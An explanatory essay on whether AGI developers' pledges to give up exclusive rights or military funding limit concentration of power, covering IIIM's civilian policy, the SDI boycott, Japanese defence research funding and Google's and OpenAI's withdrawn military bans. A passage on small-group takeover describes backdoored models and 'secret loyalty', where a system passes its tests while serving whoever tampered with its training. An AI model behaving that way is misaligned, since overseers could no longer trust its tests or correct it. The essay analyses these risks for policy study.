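# Pledges by AGI developers to give up exclusive commercial rights or military funding, and whether they limit concentration of power

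## What the two promises are and what they are meant to prevent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Since 2015, some of the companies and research institutes trying to build it have made public promises about what they will and will not do with it. Two of these promises are meant to keep a single owner or a single army from controlling AGI. In one, a developer gives up exclusive commercial rights by promising not to use patents, copyright, trade secrets or exclusive licences to stop others from using its designs. In the other, a developer refuses military funding, meaning money from armed forces or for military purposes.

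Developers do not agree on what counts as AGI, which matters when a contract depends on the definition. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a test of commercial output. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) prefers a test that combines autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them), each at or above the level of the most capable people. A chess program, for example, has intelligence but not generality. Aguirre argues that only the combination lets a system replace a person outright.

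### Three routes to concentrated power

Here, concentration of power means that one person, company or government can impose its will on others because it controls AI that they cannot match or check. The world is some way from that. In *Extreme power concentration*, an essay for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1%. This is partly because large projects need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Leaders have to pay these workers and persuade them that the work is at least tolerable, and the workers can strike, leak or refuse. With an AI workforce, leaders would no longer need their cooperation. Access to the best systems would also be uneven, since companies already use some models internally without releasing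 them.

A company could concentrate power by outgrowing the institutions meant to check it. A developer might automate its own research, so that each AI improves the next. If this loop is strong, a lead of a few months could widen into a temporary monopoly worth trillions of dollars a year, and a company that kept growing faster than everyone else for long enough would end up owning almost everything. Hadshar concedes that many things could interrupt this. But a company could escape control well before it owned that much. If AI firms rather than workers came to supply most tax revenue, governments would lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own systems internally, also describes firms acquiring intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons like those states have, but without the same democratic checks.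 Governments might then come to depend on a company for critical operations, which would give it power without anyone having planned a seizure.

Some developers accept that AI companies could concentrate power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called AI companies the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments because they have the datacentres, the most advanced models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as precedents, both cases of firms capturing a state or acting like one.

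A government could also concentrate power by ceasing to need the cooperation of its soldiers and officials. Rulers both need and fear the people who carry weapons for them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on civilian control of AI, draws on research into coups which finds that whether military units comply depends partly on visible signs of who is in control and how much support they expect. An automated force would obey whatever chain of command its builders had trained it to follow. Amodei gives the example of a drone army that carries out unlawful orders professional soldiers would be more likely to object to. He adds that AI surveillance could infer the intimate details of every citizen's life from information that is already widely available. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether military AI is designed to follow the law or a particular official's orders.

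*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that a leader who replaces soldiers with AI becomes dependent on the firms that provide it, which gives those firms power over the state. Democracies now erode more often through elected leaders who stretch their powers than through classic coups, so a promise that covers weapons but not surveillance may miss the more likely danger.

The remaining route is a takeover by a small group inside a company or a government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways such a group could take over military AI: political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyberattack. Hadshar adds secret loyalty, in which a system passes its tests and behaves as its users expect while serving whoever tampered with its training. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may talk. A few battalions have sometimes been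 enough, though, because they persuaded the rest of the army to stand aside, and AI could further reduce the number of people needed. Hadshar points out that seizing one institution would still not give the group control of everything, since no single government today makes all the important decisions.

It is unclear how likely any of this is. The feedback loop in AI research may be weak, which would let rivals catch up. Commercial competition may keep putting better models into everyone's hands, and voters, courts and the press will defend the power they have. Concentration might also reduce some risks. A developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety, and if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, fewer people could use them to make biological weapons. Hadshar thinks other measures could manage those risks, but does not claim that they would eliminate the trade-off.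 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether people can still correct mistakes.

Both promises have this problem. Opening a design to everyone weakens a possible monopoly, but the developer can then no longer keep the design from people who would misuse it. A developer that avoids ties with the armed forces may deny a government one source of power while leaving its own power unchecked. Hadshar warns of the same trade-off in regulation, where closer government oversight of AI companies makes a takeover by companies harder but a takeover by officials easier.

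### Four promises that people confuse

A developer that gives up exclusive rights to a design allows others to use it. Developers usually do this through a non-assertion pledge, a public promise not to sue people who use a patented invention, generally on conditions. A developer that makes this pledge can still sell products, earn as much as the market allows and keep its trained models on its own servers.

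Giving up profit determines who gets the money, but it doesn't prevent a monopoly. A company could cap what investors can earn, or promise to give away part of an enormous windfall, and still hold every patent and share none of its technology.

Refusing military funding restricts where a developer's money comes from, but it does not stop an army from using what the developer publishes. The two promises can conflict, because a developer that also lets anyone use its designs gives up its legal means of keeping armies from using them, unless the licence forbids military use.

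A military use restriction prohibits particular military uses of a product, whoever pays. A company can adopt one and still sell to the armed forces. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that *The Intercept* sued to obtain. Suppliers with such ties can nevertheless write limits into their terms. The alternative is an "all lawful uses" term, which lets a government customer do anything with the model that the law allows. The two arrangements differ only where the law is silent or out of date. Amodei gives the example that American law lets agencies buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk.

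### Why developers make them

Some people do not want their work to kill anyone or to help a government spy on its citizens. This reason applies even if refusing would not change the outcome, so an engineer can refuse to build a weapon while fully expecting somebody else to build it.

Fear of an arms race is a different kind of reason, because it depends on what others do. In its Charter, OpenAI says it is concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, and it commits to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. In Aguirre's account, each country fears that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage, and every company and country in the race believes it is the best steward of the resulting power. Refusing to arm one side might slow such a race, but only if no other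 supplier arms that side instead.

Developers also say they want the benefits of AGI to be public. OpenAI committed to using any influence it obtains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power", though "unduly" is open to broad interpretation.

A promise can also help a developer win the trust of recruits who have other offers, donors who want their money to produce a public good, and regulators who are deciding whether to legislate. Legislators have a reason to wait if companies appear to police themselves. Regulators were present in September 2026 when six companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, as voters' concerns about AI were growing ahead of the midterm elections. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourselves.

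Outsiders can rarely tell these motives apart, and most developers probably have several. But some motives last longer than others. A promise made on moral grounds lasts about as long as the people who hold those views stay in charge. A promise that a young institute makes to attract staff and donations stops being useful to the institute once it can pay market salaries and raise capital from investors.

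### How firmly a promise can bind

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would cost the promiser more than keeping it. Let *G* be what the developer would gain by breaking its word, *p* the chance that someone both notices the breach and can act on it, and *L* the loss that this person can then impose. The promise is credible as long as

*p × L > G*.

With AGI, *G*, the gain from breaking the promise, can change greatly over time. It is close to zero for a small laboratory with no product and no military customers, so almost any promise the laboratory makes is credible. For a company about to own the most valuable technology in the world, *G* could be larger than any fine or loss of reputation. A promise can therefore be sincere and credible when a developer makes it, yet fail in the situation it was meant for.

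The legal form of a promise largely fixes *p* and *L*. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the forms are these:

| Form | Who can hold the developer to it | How the developer gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | As a rule nobody in court; staff, customers and critics can complain | Issues a new statement |
| Internal policy | Its own board and managers | Rewrites the policy |
| Licence | Users, who can cite it in their defence if the developer sues | Offers later versions on new terms |
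| Contract | The other party | Renegotiates, or pays damages |
| Charitable purpose | Usually a state attorney general; members of the public seldom can | Obtains the consent of a regulator or court |
| Statute | Government agencies and courts | Persuades the legislature to change the law |

The White House standards of September 2026 belong at the top of the table. President Trump called them "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed the one-page document, which states no consequences for a company that ignores it. An earlier set of White House commitments, from 2023, eventually had 16 signatories. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments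 to the White House?* (2025) found that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, they gave the public no way to verify what the companies had done. In the terms above, *p* was close to zero, regardless of *L*.

Internal policies are longer and more specific, but the company can rewrite them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which grades several systems of AI governance, gives the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments a failing mark for accountability; no institution can compel a laboratory to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment. Amodei considers the flexibility useful. He writes that, in Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, a rigid list of requirements tends to direct most of the compliance effort to things that turn out not to matter, while large risks go unlisted. That argument is fair for technical tests, which have to change with the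 technology, but much less persuasive for a promise to refuse military funding, which does not need updating.

The stronger forms also have gaps. The two parties to a contract can negotiate a term away, even if the public was relying on it. A statute binds only within its scope. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents, but it gives the state no authority over whether they deploy a model. Still, only a statute can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that did not volunteer. Statutes are weakest when the government is the one concentrating power, because the body responsible for enforcing the limit then wants to remove it.

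### Four questions to put to a pledge

The strength of either promise depends on what the developer gives up, who can enforce the promise and would want to, and what the developer would lose by withdrawing when it is tempted to. A developer sacrifices nothing by renouncing a right it never meant to use or money that nobody had offered. Those able to enforce a promise may not want to, since an attorney general with the power to sue may prefer to settle, and a customer whose contract limits the supplier may be glad to have the limit removed.

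The fourth question is whether the promise affects who controls anything scarce. Building the most capable AI takes computing power and skilled staff, which together produce trained models. These models consist of weights, very large sets of numbers that companies can keep secret. Aguirre notes that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. A competitor with free permission to copy a patented design still lacks the chips, the staff and the weights. Refusing military money doesn't change who has these either, if private investors will pay for them. Such investors are not hard to find. Aguirre wrote that by March 2025 many of the world's biggest companies had put AI at the centre of their plans, and spending on it had reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If somebody found a way to build AGI with little computing power and few people, the design itself would be the scarce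 thing, and a promise not to monopolise it could matter a great deal.

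## An institute that takes no military money: the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines

The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), a small research institute in Reykjavik, studies the principles of intelligence and autonomy and tries to build them into machines. In 2015 its board adopted the *Civilian AI Policy*, under which the institute refuses all military money. At the time, IIIM knew of no other laboratory with such a policy. The current version, *A Civilian A.I. Policy*, dates from April 2025. The board rewrote parts of the introduction but left the numbered clauses unchanged.

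### What the policy forbids

Clause 1 commits the institute to advancing science for the benefit of humankind. Clause 2 rules out any project intended to injure people or cause them severe emotional distress, to invade their privacy or violate their human rights as the United Nations defines them, to serve unlawful activities, or to "commit or prepare for any act of violence or war".

The words "prepare for" make the ban on war work broad. An air-defence system that only fires at incoming missiles is still a preparation for war, and the policy makes no exception for self-defence. The ban on invading privacy covers surveillance, which a promise limited to weapons would not cover.

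Intentions are hard to prove, so under clause 2.1 IIIM stays out of a project if there is "any reasonable evidence" of the forbidden activities, whether it would work alone or with others.

Clause 2.2 refuses military funding, and clause 2.3 extends the refusal to partners. The institute will not work with an organisation that military authorities control, or one that military money explicitly sponsors "in part or in whole". Taken literally, this would exclude any university with a defence grant. For civilian institutions the board therefore added a threshold, the "5-15 rule". If *n* is the number of projects a partner ran in the past five years and *m* the number that military funds sponsored, IIIM refuses the partner when

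*m / n ≥ 0.15*.

If five of a partner's 40 projects are military-funded (12.5%), IIIM can work with it, but if six are (15%), IIIM has to turn it away.

However, the rule counts projects, not money. If those five projects brought in $30 million and the other 35 only $10 million, the partner would depend on the military for three-quarters of its income and still pass. A partner with six defence grants of $50,000 each, in a portfolio worth $40 million, would fail over less than 1% of its income. Partners could also manipulate the count. If the partner with six military projects split one civilian project in two, its share would fall to 6 in 41, or 14.6%, and it would become acceptable. The result also depends on what counts as the institution. A robotics laboratory that depends on defence grants could pass as part of a large university and fail on its own.

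A rule based on money would have been harder to apply, since universities publish lists of projects more readily than full financial accounts. The window also lets an institution that stops taking defence money become an acceptable partner again within five years.

### Which money counts as military

IIIM defines military funding as money "explicitly intended for furthering a military agenda", or for preparing or committing an act of war. A contract to build a missile guidance system clearly qualifies. Armed forces also fund a good deal of basic research, which is harder to classify because it isn't aimed at a particular application.

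*The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) describes a study by Widder and colleagues of the US Department of Defense's calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023. Some calls for basic research listed criteria such as building long-term relationships between university researchers and the department, or training students for the defence workforce. Widder and colleagues concluded that the label "basic" gives scientists moral cover while the grants still draw them into a military agenda. IIIM could apply its definition to these grants fairly easily, because the department stated its intention in writing.

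A better test is a Japanese scheme through which the defence ministry's procurement agency has paid universities, companies and public institutes for basic research since 2015. In its briefing for applicants, *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026), the agency (防衛装備庁) promises that researchers may publish freely and that officials will not classify their findings. Reviewers do not consider whether a result could be useful in defence equipment. For 2026 the agency added medicine to its list of topics, including trauma care and post-traumatic stress. But the briefing states that the purpose of the whole scheme is to contribute to future defence research and development. A grant to study post-traumatic stress would therefore come from a fund with a military purpose, although the project itself might have none. IIIM's definition depends on what the funds are for, so the institute would probably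 have to refuse the grant.

The word "explicitly" causes the opposite problem when nobody states the military purpose. In 2022, The Asia Business Daily's *"Not Conducting War Technology Research"... Japanese Scientists Opposing the 'Far-Right'* quoted Atsushi Sunami of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, who pointed out that the agency's plans covered radar to detect missiles and sensors to track submarines without calling them military. If a civilian science ministry paid for the same sensors, clause 2.2 would allow the grant. Only the "reasonable evidence" test in clause 2.1 might stop it, and the policy appoints nobody outside the institute to apply that test. Some such gap is hard to avoid, since a rule against everything an army might find useful would rule out most AI research.

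### Why IIIM refused, and what it gave up

The board's main reason is that military bodies have paid for a large share of AI research. It argues that this can fuel a continual arms race, so more research with civilian aims might make conflict less likely. Its other reason is surveillance. In the 2015 text, the board praises Edward Snowden for exposing the US National Security Agency's spying, while in the 2025 text it refers more generally to governments that breach their own constitutions.

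Both versions also include the question of who will benefit from AI, and the 2025 version adds "a handful of countries or companies" to the possible answers. No clause addresses the concern about companies. Under the 5-15 rule, a technology company with a near-monopoly and few defence projects would be an acceptable partner. The policy also does not restrict how armies use research that IIIM publishes.

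It is difficult to say what the institute has given up by refusing military money. Neither version mentions a declined grant or a rejected partner. Iceland has no standing army, so the institute's own government was never likely to offer it a large defence research budget. The board can rewrite the policy at any time but left the clauses unchanged for ten years, which is evidence of its sincerity. It is only weak evidence, though, that the board would keep the promise if it received a serious offer.

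Most other AGI developers also appeared to take no military money. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched public sources for every active AGI project in the world. They found 72, of which nine had identifiable military connections, fewer than in 2017. These connections mostly involved basic research, often at American universities with grants from military research agencies such as DARPA, and the survey found no major strategic military programme to build AGI. The search would have missed classified work, so nine is a minimum.

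The survey also gave every project equal weight, although the largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were two of the four largest. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia note that Google has since announced work on generative AI with the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin, so a count weighted by project size might now give a different result. They also cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending rose between 2022 and 2023 from $269 million to $4.3 billion, 95% of the federal total. These figures are for AI in general, not AGI in particular. In the narrower field of AI for games, *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (Cook, 2021) found 28 papers with military funding or military co-authors at two conferences over five years, 15 of them in the final year. Cook thought this was probably an undercount, since most papers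 do not state who funded them.

### American scientists and "Star Wars"

The 1980s boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is a better test of whether a refusal can hold back a military programme, because thousands of American scientists refused together, whereas IIIM refused alone. SDI was President Reagan's plan for a space-based shield against nuclear missiles, which critics called "Star Wars". By spring 1985 the programme's research office was recruiting hard at universities. That year, in *Statement on Star Wars*, a group of computer scientists at Berkeley (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985) announced that they would neither apply for nor accept its money. Physicists at Cornell and Illinois ran the largest campaign.

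By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed a pledge of non-participation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Physics Today reported majorities in 59 physics departments and named Steven Weinberg and Philip Anderson among the signers. Kogut, one of the organisers, says in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the total later reached nearly 7,000, including 21 Nobel laureates.

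The programme still found researchers. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that scientists had sent in 3,000 unsolicited basic-research proposals early in 1986, and that the office could fund only 10% of them. Even a very large boycott would therefore mostly have changed which scientists got the money. The programme's chief scientist, James Ionson, said the pledge would have no impact because most signers worked in irrelevant fields. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Lisbeth Gronlund, one of the campaign's spokespeople, also conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

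But the organisers and signers also hoped to persuade the public and Congress to withdraw their support for the programme. The faculty text, which the American Physical Society (APS) has reproduced, warns that individual researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to the programme just when officials wanted prestigious names to win over Congress. This argument holds despite the 3,000 proposals, because a government can replace a physicist much more easily than the approval of the country's best-known physicists. Critics of SDI hoped in 1986 that the pledge would slow its funding, though the pledge's influence would be hard to separate from that of the many other arguments against the programme. Few legislators have heard of IIIM, so its approval matters much less.

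Some people who disliked SDI also criticised the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina wrote that he was deeply concerned about the programme's goals, yet urged extreme caution about restraining university research and putting pressure on colleagues. His objection applies more strongly to an institution's ban than to a personal pledge. A physicist who signed gave up only her own grants, whereas IIIM's policy binds everyone who works there, including those who think some defence research is justified, although they can work elsewhere.

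### Japanese universities stop refusing

IIIM's policy cites Japan as a shining example for keeping military research out of its universities for over half a century, but notes that the country was already relaxing the rule in 2015. Later events in Japan show how a refusal to do military research can fail even when a whole profession shares it.

In 1950 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, vowed never to take part in research for war, and in 1967 it extended the vow to research for military purposes. The council's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed both vows and attributed them to remorse over scientists' cooperation in past wars. It also criticised the defence ministry's new funding scheme, partly because officials rather than outside experts oversee ongoing projects. In a 2026 briefing, the agency that runs the scheme responds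 that its advisers cannot change a research plan against the researcher's wishes.

The Council asked each university to review proposals that might serve military research. Universities could block an application, because the scheme accepts one only with the consent of the researcher's employer. Study International's *Japanese academics warned to ‘think twice’ before taking part in military research* reported in 2017 that Hiroshima and Kansai universities would not give that consent.

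The agency's briefing provides the figures up to 2025. The 2026 budget is the government's draft figure. The 2026 application figures come from a J-CAST ニュース report, *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026). The number of successful university projects in 2026 comes from an editorial in しんぶん赤旗, the Communist Party's newspaper, which opposes the scheme, *主張/軍民両用研究/研究者を欺く軍事動員やめよ* (2026).

| Year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | University projects accepted | All projects accepted |
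|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 4 | 9 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 5 | 10 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 0 | 14 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 1 | 24 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 8 | 25 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 20 | 49 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 30 | 47 |

Many universities turned down money. In 2017 the budget grew eighteenfold, but universities sent in no more applications than the year before. In an interview summarised by Japan Press Weekly (2019), the astrophysicist Satoru Ikeuchi suggested that the Science Council's objection might explain the falling numbers. The objection cannot fully explain the fall, because applications had already dropped by more than half in 2016, before the Council issued its statement.

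The scheme went ahead despite the lack of academics. In 2019 the agency accepted 21 projects, 18 of them from companies and public research institutes. The money was still spent, though the refusal may have kept some good ideas from the defence ministry.

The refusal gave way within a few years after 2022. The Science Council softened its position that year by acknowledging that civilian and defence technology overlap, according to Asia Education Review's *University Interest Surges as Applications Triple for Japan's Defence Fund*. The ministry then added a ¥1 billion subsidy for research that scientists direct themselves. Universities also needed the money, because by 2017 their general research budgets had already been shrinking for a decade or more. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the change to financial pressure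 and geopolitical instability. In October 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, welcomed the record numbers and said that academia's attitude to defence had clearly changed.

By then the scheme was accepting about one university application in ten, about the same rate as SDI's research office in 1986. A Japanese university that refuses the money today therefore leaves it to another university. Refusal by employers may also soon matter less. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* (2026) reports that the government plans to set up research bases outside universities by fiscal 2030 to help build foundations for defence-related research. Depending on how the government employs people there, it might no longer need a university's consent.

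### Whether careful researchers should stay away

If the work goes on anyway, refusing the money may remove the people who would have done it most carefully. Researchers who defend taking Pentagon grants for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, argue that the Department of War will build AI systems whether or not they help, and will build worse ones without them. They add that much of the money pays for basic science of the kind a civilian agency would support. They also think the department has a stronger reason than commercial laboratories to solve alignment, because it cannot field a weapon that pursues hidden objectives or behaves unpredictably in new conditions.

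Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who work on AI in Montreal, disagree. They argue that researchers are implicated in AI weapons even if they never work on one, because they contribute to the system that produces the weapons and benefit from its grants and salaries. Basic research implicates them too, they say, because it brings universities and the military closer together, makes the relationship seem normal, and helps knowledge and staff move between them. They advise researchers to seek money from civilian government grants, trustworthy foundations or crowdfunding instead.

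They accept that not everyone can refuse military funding. A tenured professor may be able to influence where a department gets its money, but a doctoral student on a visa has little influence and more to lose. They suggest that researchers who cannot avoid military funding examine how their work serves military agendas and look for ways to sabotage those agendas through collective action. Sabotage is much harder to defend than refusal, because it means taking a sponsor's money while working against the sponsor. It would also give defence agencies a reason to avoid funding anyone with scruples.

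The case for taking part depends on how easily the sponsor can replace a person who refuses. The SDI programme had ten applicants for every grant, so one careful physicist probably made little difference by joining or staying away. Alignment is a smaller field, and a sponsor that loses one of its few experts might get noticeably worse work. The case is therefore stronger for alignment researchers than it was for physicists in 1986. But better research helps only if the people who build and use the weapons act on it, and a scientist with a basic research grant has no say in that.

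If alignment means that a system does what its commanders intend, a well-aligned weapon would prevent accidents, but it would also never refuse an order. Soldiers who might disobey are one of the few checks on a leader who wants to use the army against the population. Alignment researchers could preserve some of that check by trying to build systems that refuse unlawful orders. But a military sponsor might not want to pay for this work, and would still decide whether to include the results in the finished system.

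## Google and OpenAI: military bans that were withdrawn

Google and OpenAI each had a rule against military uses of their AI, and each withdrew it. Both companies build models that armed forces want to buy, whereas IIIM has kept its promise for over ten years but has had no known offer that would tempt it to do otherwise. The companies' rules were also narrower than IIIM's, because they restricted how the technology could be used and neither company promised to refuse military funding altogether.

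### The condition in DeepMind's sale

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014. *DeepMind and Google*, a history of the relationship, puts the price at $600 million. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms because he wanted Google's cash and computing power without losing control of the lab.

TIME reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had made Google promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. A year later, TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* described the promise as covering "military or weapons purposes". A ban on surveillance would also affect sales to police forces and intelligence agencies. Neither company has published the wording, so outsiders cannot tell which version is right, how long the promise was meant to last, or whether it was part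 of the contract for DeepMind's sale to Google. Hassabis did not object when TIME's interviewer called it a contract he had signed.

Even if Google's promise was a binding contract, hardly anyone was in a position to enforce it. The sellers would have had the claim, but the early investors had made a 5,000% return and would have lost nothing if Google broke the promise, and the founders now worked for Google. DeepMind, as a subsidiary, could not realistically sue its owner.

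Google also promised an ethics board to oversee how it used DeepMind's work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told The Guardian that he couldn't think of another small group that had set up such a mechanism when a large company acquired it. According to The Verge, The Economist reported in 2019 that the board owned any AGI that DeepMind created, but outsiders never learned who sat on it. TIME found that it met only once. DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy in 2021 and failed, and The Verge reported that a different board, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee the lab's future work. By the time Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team in 2023, everyone who might have held Google to its promise had sold their shares or worked for Google.

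### Project Maven and Google's AI principles

Google made its next promise publicly, under pressure from its employees. In 2018 it was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned, after which Google decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). It then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

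The principles were weaker than the promise to DeepMind. TIME points out that they did not rule out selling AI to armed forces, and that they let Google build technology that might cause harm if the company judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The restriction on weapons also depended on their main purpose. A language model is not designed to injure anyone, so Google could argue that it was allowed to sell one to an army, whatever the army then did with it.

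Still, the principles seem to have cost Google some business. Later in 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might have withdrawn anyway.

The distinction between building weapons and supplying customers became important once Google included DeepMind's technology in its cloud services. Google's cloud customers included the Israeli government and its defence ministry, under the Project Nimbus contract. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking its leaders to investigate military use, cut off military users and set up a body to keep them out. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting that DeepMind would not design or deploy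 AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of use. Three months after the letter, TIME's sources said Google had met none of the employees' demands.

Google said Nimbus was not aimed at classified work, or at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. However, several employees told TIME that for privacy reasons the company can see little of what government customers do on its systems, so Google might not have been able to tell whether a customer was breaking the terms Ibrahim had cited.

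### Google drops the list of banned applications

In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the current principles call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights. Google justified the update by citing global competition in AI and calling for companies and governments to cooperate on national security.

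Hassabis defended the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying that the company's values and intent had not changed and that a project's benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Soon afterwards, he told TIME that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win.

He is right that the 2018 principles already contained the balancing test. But they also listed things that Google would not do however large the benefits, and the update removed that list and kept only the balancing. Anyone who sees a contract can check it against a ban on weapons, but outsiders would find it very hard to show that a company had broken a promise to weigh benefits against risks, because the company decides how much each one counts.

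The balancing has still occasionally led Google to refuse work. Bloomberg News reported that in February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although the official explanation was a lack of resources. A contest for drone swarms has an obvious purpose, which makes it much easier to review than a general-purpose model.

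### OpenAI stops barring "military and warfare"

OpenAI's ban was in its usage policy, which customers accept when they use its products. Until January 2024 the policy listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses. Read literally, this barred armies from using ChatGPT even for routine office work. OpenAI then removed the phrase but still forbade using its services to harm others or develop weapons. It said that it wanted rules that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA to secure important software.

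Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says the change made lucrative Pentagon contracts possible. Both explanations could be true. The old rule did forbid a lot of harmless work, but OpenAI could have made exceptions for cybersecurity or medicine and kept the rest of the ban.

Within a year, in December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons manufacturer Anduril on defences against drones. In June 2025 it signed a prototype agreement with the Pentagon, which HigherGov, a database of American government contracts, shows was later extended by a year, to June 2027. Official announcements give the agreement's value as $200 million, but HigherGov lists a potential value of just under $2 million. The likely explanation is that the Pentagon could spend up to $200 million but had committed only about 1% of this at the start.

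### The July 2025 awards and what the records show

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a task over several steps. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, but it had previously expressed interest in areas such as intelligence analysis and logistics (Albon, 2025: *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

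In September 2026, Biddle published over 400 pages of contract records, many of them heavily redacted. Under all four agreements, the companies were to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, who researches military AI at Cambridge, told Biddle that the records were apparently the first explicit account of how closely the laboratories and the Pentagon work together.

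The companies also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon and forecast the risks of their own future models, so that it could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. Her concern is reasonable, though nobody knows more about an unreleased model than the company training it. The arrangement could also give one government early warning of capabilities unknown to the public and other countries.

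Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. The most disputed document is a version of OpenAI's contract that, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number.

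OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract does not contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

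It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI accepted the clause, but its own explanation confirms that the Pentagon asked for it. The request may have had an ordinary purpose, since a model trained for the public might decline to discuss explosives with a bomb disposal team or blast injuries with an army surgeon. However, asking for "minimal" refusals does not distinguish these unhelpful refusals from refusals to assist with something unlawful. The possibility that soldiers will disobey is a check on those who command them, and a model that refuses as little as possible would not provide it.

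### What Google signed in 2026

The 2025 agreements were for prototypes. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the models on its classified networks for "all lawful uses". OpenAI and xAI accepted, Anthropic refused, and Google signed in late April.

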